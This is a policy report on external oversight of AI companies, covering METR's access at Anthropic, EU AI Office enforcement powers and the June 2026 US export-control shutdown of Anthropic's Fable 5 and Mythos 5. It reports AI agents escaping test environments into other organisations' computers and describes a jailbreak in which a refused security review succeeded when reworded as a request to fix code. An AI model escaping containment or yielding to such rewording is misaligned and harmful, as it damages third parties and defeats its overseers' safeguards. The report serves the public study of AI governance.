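METR published the most widely reported findings on 5 November, after spending about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but called that number very uncertain. It also found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its public risk report of August, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

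Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful for these conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said the project was separate from the embedded team, so the redactions do not show how Anthropic will use its rights under the October agreement.

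McCandlish's second reason is serious, since a report meant to warn about speed should not add to it. But it is only a reason not to publish the full evidence. A public authority could still read that evidence in confidence and check METR's reasoning without helping a competitor.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. The company admits the comparison is imperfect. The two arrangements differ most in the legal basis for access.

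In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Federal law lets its examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank does not choose the examiners or confine them to one part of the business. The bank can give them legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else, whereas Anthropic withholds privileged documents from METR.

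Banks pay for their own supervision through compulsory fees to the agency that employs the examiners, so a bank cannot withhold payment over a result it dislikes. Senior examiners must also wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have recently overseen.

If examiners find a serious problem, the OCC can order the bank to stop the practice, fine it or remove its directors. In an emergency it can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately, and it can close a failing bank and appoint a receiver. The AI evaluators cannot issue orders. A contract determines what they can see, and the company can decline to renew it.

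AI evaluators have more freedom to speak than bank examiners do. Examination reports on US banks are confidential, and even the banks may not publish them. The OCC can work in private because it has the power to act on what it learns. An evaluator such as METR can only inform other people, so a redaction that would barely affect a bank examiner's work may remove most of the evaluator's influence.

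Legal power does not guarantee good supervision either. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve, which supervised it, concluded in its own review that its staff had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. An AI authority with the OCC's powers would still need staff willing to use them early.

### Objections and replies

Critics worry that the companies choose their own examiners, and some draw a parallel with conflicts of interest in accounting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR replies that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million. The companies give it free use of their models, but it depends more on their granting access, because without another invitation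 it has little to report. Its criticisms of Anthropic are good evidence that it has not become lenient, but it might still press less hard in a future negotiation over access.

Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic is working on evaluations with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to a joint effort on new safeguards.

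Employees may also hesitate to speak to assessors. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its investigation of the July intrusion at Hugging Face, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. All three have said that the November terms make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they give employees who saw them a reason to be careful with assessors.

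The evaluators also have no power to stop a company. After the November report, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. She based this on her reading of the report and the policy, and McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis. If METR and Anthropic disagree, METR can argue its case in public, but Anthropic decides what its policy requires.

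Anthropic's revisions and OpenAI's repairs suggest that publicity sometimes changes what companies do. But neither company had to delay a model or give up revenue to make these changes, so they are weak evidence of how a company would respond if an evaluator recommended halting a training run.

The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, has said the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. METR says it now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, partners with the British institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. If METR's methods miss a risk, several overseers may miss it too.

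Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks get whole teams with rotating staff. AI can help with the reading, but it makes its own errors. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers'.

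Defenders answer that an imperfect team is better than none, and that the work should become easier to staff as more organisations gain experience. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, hopes that every leading developer will adopt Anthropic's model. More evaluators would ease the shortage, but their access would still depend on the companies. Perez therefore proposes that the law give supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence used to decide whether to halt a system. This would prevent a company from responding to a damaging report by narrowing the evaluators' next assignment.

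## The EU AI Office: information, access and withdrawal by legal order

The European Union already has a legal right to the kind of evidence Perez proposes. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information from the companies that make advanced AI models, test the models itself and order companies to take them off the European market. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and its powers come from the AI Act of 2024.

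The Office supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many different tasks. Every provider (the company that develops such a model and puts it on the market) must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers. These include cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

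These duties apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. They took effect in August 2025, a year before the Office could enforce them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models already on the market when the duties took effect generally have until August 2027 to comply.

### Questions, tests and withdrawal

Article 91, the mildest of the three powers, lets the European Commission ask a provider for the documents that the Act obliges it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, list the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

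If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model under the European Commission's *Article 92* power, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, in particular when its panel of scientific advisers raises an alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. It can demand access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which other software uses to send the model requests, or through further technical means, including source code.

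In July, the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out what those further means can include. It lists access to the model's weights and the servers that host it, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. On paper, this is more access than even METR has at Anthropic, where the model's architecture is off limits. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This protects the tests, since a provider that could read the questions could train its model to pass them.

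Under Article 93, the European Commission can tell a provider to meet its legal duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also tell the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The legal text calls each of these a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

Under Article 93, a demand to reduce a risk depends on the results of an evaluation, but a withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission, and eventually the courts, must therefore answer Perez's question about the trigger, or how much evidence justifies a stop. The vague wording lets the Commission act in an unforeseen emergency, but a company could also use it to contest the order.

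The July regulation adds a faster route by letting the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission can do this when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one. A model's danger does not justify the measures by itself, but a provider that releases a plainly dangerous model has probably neglected its duty to reduce the risk.

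### Dialogue and binding commitments

The Office may, but doesn't have to, open a structured dialogue with the provider before it uses any of the three powers. Before a demand for access, the dialogue covers the provider's own tests, safeguards and internal procedures. Before a demand for changes, the provider of a model with systemic risk can use the dialogue to offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make them legally binding and close the matter.

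Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case by promising to change their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law. If a company breaks its promise, the Commission can reopen the proceedings. The procedure suits a technical field because the company knows its own system and can often devise a repair sooner than a regulator could specify one. But the Office needs enough expertise to tell a real repair from a superficial one before it gives up its other options.

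Most supervision is informal. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where talking is not sufficient. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can expect fewer formal requests than those that have not, such as Meta.

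### Fines

Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies whether the provider intentionally or negligently breaks its duties under the Act, ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers, refuses access for an evaluation or disregards a demand for changes.

Article 101 does not set a lower maximum fine for refusing information or access, even in the text consolidated to 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments. Christoph wrongly gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. This may come from Article 99, which, according to the legal news service Mondaq, sets those amounts for companies that give national authorities incorrect information about AI systems. If the fine for refusal were lower than the fine for a violation, a company that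 expected a damaging evaluation could save money by keeping the evaluators out.

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the 3% maximum at more than €9 billion. Fines also take time. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the penalty. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each new request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. A fine can make a company more careful in future, but it does not stop a system that is already causing damage.

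### The first requests

The Commission first used its powers in late August 2026, when it sent letters requesting information from AI companies, probably on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives that date. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had already confirmed them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The later date falls on the weekend when Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn, which may explain the discrepancy.

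Some of the letters dealt with safety. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release.

The other letters, about copyright and training data, went to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in this group alone, but Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) gives more than 30 as the total for both safety and copyright. Virkkunen later spoke of about ten companies asked about safety and about 20 asked about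 copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

Article 91 requires model providers to answer the letters, although they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the separate rules for AI systems (finished products such as chatbots), a provider may decline to answer a simple request.

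By October the Office was also asking about the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. On 6 November it asked both companies more specifically how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved in the incidents and which of them had happened in Europe.

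Virkkunen disclosed this follow-up to reporters in Lisbon and explained why it was needed. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she said that the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that these two companies and others sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

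Commission officials had given a more reassuring account in July, saying that both companies had told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can report only the incidents it has noticed. This seriously limits Article 91. A legal demand can force a company to disclose what it would prefer to keep quiet, but even an honest and complete answer will omit an agent's escape if nobody at the company has seen it.

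Two other channels might narrow the gap. The July regulation provides for companies to share information with the Commission through an API in real time or close to it. The Commission would set the method and duration. Such a feed would be closer to telemetry than to a report, but someone would have to design and monitor it. The Office has also opened a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers. An engineer who notices something odd in the logs can report it there before the company decides whether it counts as an incident.

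The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sought similar material without an AI law, using its authority over unfair and deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Articles 91 to 93 give the AI Office no equivalent power to question executives about a model, although it can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates the AI systems it supervises. But the FTC is enforcing consumer protection law, which does not easily cover an agent that attacks another company during a test.

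### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Some lawyers doubt that the Office has the authority to ask about the summer's incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore presents the two cases as a test of how far the law extends.

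A Commission official accepted part of the objection. The official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The companies may contest this reading in court.

The official's position is reasonable about harm but weak on prevention, because it would let the Office investigate an escape but gives it no clear basis for inspecting a test environment before a model escapes. Companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Office may know that a model exists for some time before it can clearly demand to examine it.

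### Mythos Preview and the risk of access

In the spring of 2026, before the enforcement powers took effect, the Commission could ask for access to AI models but could not require it. Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies. By May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about the model and still had no access, while the British institute had been testing it since April. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being asked. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that European regulators depended on companies volunteering access.

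The Commission can now demand access to models, a power the British institute lacks. It is less certain that the Commission could have used this power to get access to Mythos Preview. The rules apply to models on the EU market, and Anthropic might have argued that a restricted programme for chosen partners did not put the model on that market.

At a Commission briefing in May, a Politico journalist asked what would protect a model once EU officials had access to it, since that access could end up in the wrong hands. The spokesman, Thomas Regnier, promised the necessary precautions but gave no details. The worry is reasonable because an overseer that can use a dangerous model with its safeguards off is an attractive target for thieves, especially if it examines models from several companies. METR has already had a key stolen, though it was only for public models.

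The July regulation addresses part of this security risk. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must assess the expert's security arrangements, and the expert must maintain them throughout the work. But using the power to switch off a provider's logs would make it harder to spot an intruder with an evaluator's login. Somebody therefore has to record evaluators' access. The record could be a log that only the Commission can read, but the Commission would then need staff to read it.

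The form of access also affects the danger. A provider can cancel a stolen login but cannot retrieve stolen weights, so it is usually safer for evaluators to work on the provider's servers than to copy a model to Brussels. The Commission is nevertheless building secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself, and it is in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to the German trade site etailment. Such environments would make the Office less dependent on equipment the company controls. They would also have to be at least as secure as the company's, which cannot be taken for granted after the summer's incidents at both companies and at the British institute.

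### The people behind the powers

Virkkunen said in October that evaluating these models was becoming harder and required talent, expertise and enough time. The Office is short of talent and expertise. Christoph described it in May as significantly under-resourced for its mandate, with only a small unit responsible for models with systemic risk. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The British institute already has more than 100 technical staff, even though it does not have to impose fines or enforce copyright rules. The 2026 amendments added to the Office's workload by making it supervise AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model.

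The Office makes up for some of this with outside advisers. Its scientific panel has 60 independent experts, most of them academics, who serve renewable two-year terms. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and specialists in cyberattacks, risk assessment and the measurement of computing power. The European Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control and how well models can be monitored. Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, is the Office's lead scientific adviser and sits on the panel.

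The panel can start action as well as give advice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority can issue an alert about a systemic risk, and the Office can then request information, evaluate the model or demand changes. The panel can also ask the Commission to seek information from a provider if a third of its members agree. People outside the Commission's hierarchy can therefore press a hesitant regulator to act, which is possible at few of the bodies described so far.

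National politics shaped the scientific panel's membership. Before the selection, Zenner (2025) complained in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that member states had insisted on at least one expert each and on 80% of the seats for Europeans. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, doubted that the smallest countries could all supply an expert with deep experience of advanced models. The final list does include well-known specialists from North America and Britain. But the 60 members have other jobs, so they cannot replace a permanent team that can spend weeks attacking one model.

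If the Office needs such a team, it can hire outside evaluators, but the best qualified often already work with the companies. Before it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider any contract that the expert has had with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sound, but it further limits the small number of evaluators the Commission can choose from. Apollo Research and METR, for example, would have to explain their ties to OpenAI before they could examine a model for the Commission.

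For now the Office relies heavily on tests that the companies arrange. The Act requires providers of very capable models to use outside experts, and the Commission included guidance on conducting such evaluations with its August requests. Reviewing an evaluation takes fewer people than running one, but the reviewers must be able to recognise a test that was too easy or a result that reflects the test set-up more than the model.

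### What a withdrawal order would stop

If the Commission ordered an American company to withdraw a hosted model, the company would have to stop offering it in the EU, both in its own apps and through its API. European companies that had built products on the model would lose access to it. The model would keep running on the company's servers, and customers in the United States or India could still use it.

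The company could also keep using the model itself. Article 93 concerns making a model available on the market, defined in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute as supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. A company that runs a model for its own research in California is not supplying it to anyone in Europe. A withdrawal order would therefore not have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face, because the agents came from OpenAI's internal tests. The Act's stop-button requirement for high-risk systems would not have helped either, since it covers uses such as recruitment, not a developer's experiments.

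The definition of supply includes supply free of charge, so the Commission could also order a provider to stop offering published weights in Europe. The order would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

Even where a withdrawal order applies, the company has to carry it out, because the Commission cannot shut the model down itself. If the company refused, the Commission's main recourse under the Act would be a fine, which is a stronger threat to a company with many European customers than to one with few. The threat is weakest for developers' most capable systems, because a company that keeps its best model for internal use has nothing on the European market to withdraw.

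## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic objected publicly but complied, taking both models offline for everyone in less than five hours. This was seven weeks before the EU's AI Office gained the power to order a model off the market.

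Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Like the earlier Mythos Preview, it went only to selected partners, through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Its classifiers block requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

### From release to restoration

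Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards) in Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon notified Anthropic promptly. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described the problem to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

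At 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down because of a national security threat they did not explain, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An administration official said the two sides had talked for hours that morning. The models stayed up past the deadline. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

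Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick let the company restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

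### Why the order stopped the models for everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to the person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The order therefore covered a French tourist in Boston, a user in Paris and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

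Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and Lutnick had warned of civil and criminal penalties, so the only safe way to comply was to cut off everyone. The government seems to have intended this. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening between Lutnick and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said the order meant Anthropic could not have the model out, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

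It is harder to explain why the order included Mythos 5, since the model's approved users already had a version with fewer safeguards and did not need a jailbreak. One possible reason is the suspicion, reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), that a group linked to China had used Mythos. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls a few weeks earlier over a foreign company's access to the model. A source close to Anthropic said it had revoked that access without any such threat.

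When Mythos 5 was withdrawn, companies also lost a tool they were using to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The British government asked for an exemption for its nationals and companies, and Washington refused. thezvi notes the concern that the controls would also shut out testers at the UK AI Security Institute. That could have made it harder to study the danger the order was meant to reduce.

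### The law behind the letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

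The procedure is fast partly because few people have to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal approval to issue an "is informed" letter.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for the concern about military intelligence, but finds no precedent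 for using this provision to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

The main legal dispute is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Sending the model's weights abroad would be the clearest example of an export, but an ordinary user never receives them.

BIS had itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

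The Commerce Department could reply that access to a model leaks some of what the weights contain, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Export rules do not treat showing a foreigner the machine-readable form of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests the department could instead treat a model's individual answers as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build, say, attack software. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers.

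The critics have the stronger argument under the published rules, but no court has ruled on the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned. Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate. A company in its position has little reason to sue, because a lawsuit takes longer than a settlement and may anger the officials who can grant one. The government could therefore use the same legal theory again without having had to defend it in court.

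### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI ten days before the letter. The order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

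Under Section 3(c), the framework cannot be read to authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The executive order therefore gave Lutnick no power to stop Fable 5. It also did not forbid him to act, because the restriction covers only the framework and a separate clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws.

Administration officials nevertheless accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the executive order. This is a weak complaint about the release itself, because the agencies had until the start of August to create the process Anthropic had supposedly bypassed. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times, and a source close to the company said officials had not objected.

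The White House said in August that it had completed the framework on time, but did not publish it. The Next Web reports that the tests and the threshold for covered models are classified. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, but outsiders cannot check whether officials treat every company alike.

Kessler also told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the executive order. If a company that stays out of a framework risks an export-control letter, the framework is only partly voluntary.

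### What Amazon found

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, publicly gave the government's account. Anthropic gave its own in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and, on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The two accounts differ on the danger and on the company's conduct.

| | The government | Anthropic |
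|---|---|---|
| The bypass | A jailbreak of the safeguards separating Fable 5 from Mythos's hacking abilities | A narrow technique that mainly consisted of asking the model to fix flaws in a particular body of code |
| The danger | Serious enough for Sacks to compare it to a working cyber weapon | Some simple flaws that other public models could also find |
| The company's response | Amodei refused either to fix the bypass or to withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue, and officials gave it no details of the threat |
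| The order | A last resort | A standard that would halt almost all new models if the government applied it to everyone |

Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She said the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security problems, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris said this was ordinary defensive work.

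Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce that demonstration. The company's statement on 12 June had mentioned only the finding of minor flaws, not this exploit code.

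The comparison is good evidence that Amazon had not extracted anything unusually dangerous. It is weaker evidence about what the same technique might extract from a harder target, because a safeguard's failure on a trivial request can still reveal a weakness that matters in other cases.

thezvi proposes a direct test. Researchers would take real software with a flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot, and see whether someone using Amazon's technique on Fable 5 could exploit it too. Anthropic's published comparison does not include such a test. The government could have settled the matter with a similar result of its own, but it disclosed no specific finding. Kessler told the House committee only that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call.

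The two accounts of Amodei's conduct are easier to reconcile. Anthropic's executives spent part of 12 June arguing that the bypass was minor, and they left the model running meanwhile. Officials who believed the danger was real would have taken this as a refusal. thezvi, who thinks the government's technical case was nonsense, still argues that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down while it objected. A voluntary pause would probably have harmed the company less than the order did, and could have left Mythos 5 online.

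### What it took to restart the models

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that recognises the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well Fable 5 would withstand a new one. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

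The new classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic already set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably safe so they would miss fewer dangerous ones, and it had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Amazon's technique relied on asking a model to repair code, a common request from programmers, so a filter strict enough to catch it will interrupt some of their work. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that security professionals had complained before the order that Fable 5 blocked routine defensive tasks.

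The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both versions extraordinarily strong. If that is right, government specialists thought well of safeguards whose weakness other officials had considered dangerous enough to justify a shutdown. Both views could be correct, because strong safeguards can still have a specific gap. Kessler named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks, but that does not establish whether its staff had studied Amazon's report before Lutnick sent the letter.

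Other agencies, including the NSA, the Treasury and the White House science office, joined the technical talks, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on the basis of a BIS evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. He did not say publicly how low that risk had to be. In his earlier letter restoring Mythos 5, he had reserved the right to change the list of approved users at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

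The shutdown took only one letter and an evening because Anthropic controlled the servers and obeyed. It took another 18 days, with help from Amazon, CAISI and several agencies, to work out how serious the bypass was, build a filter and decide that the models could safely return. Stopping first and investigating afterwards is sensible when a delay could let an attacker do irreversible harm. But an authority that does this needs testers ready to start the next morning, because people who depend on the model go without it until the investigation ends.

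A public authority also needs a way to decide which jailbreaks justify halting a model. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. A scale like this would give both sides specific criteria to argue about, but a public authority should be wary of adopting one written by the companies it would apply to.

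Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, computing power for the testers' research, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. This might allow officials to find the next bypass before a model's release. But these are one company's commitments, and Anthropic wants them turned into rules for all developers.

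### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to selected partners. It had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities in advance, and officials had asked it to start with a small group. The government approved each of the roughly 20 partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). The models became generally available on 9 July.

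In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems. The company complied with the request because it considered this the best route to a wider release within weeks.

The delay lasted 13 days and did much less damage than the order to Anthropic. Nobody lost a tool they relied on, and OpenAI could keep testing its safeguards with real users. It is far better for an authority to raise doubts about a model before release than three days afterwards.

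But OpenAI's case is also harder to scrutinise, because a company that complies with an informal request leaves no order for a court to review and no official reasons for others to examine. The request to OpenAI rested on voluntary testing agreements, which Perez dates to 2024, and had no legal force. It came while Fable 5 was offline, so OpenAI had a recent example of what might follow a refusal. One person familiar with the order to Anthropic told Axios that the order had in practice created a licensing regime, since companies would not defy the White House.

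### Could officials use the power against a company they dislike?

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in a bitter dispute. The Pentagon had wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's models and labelled it a supply-chain risk, the first time it had applied that label to an American business. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

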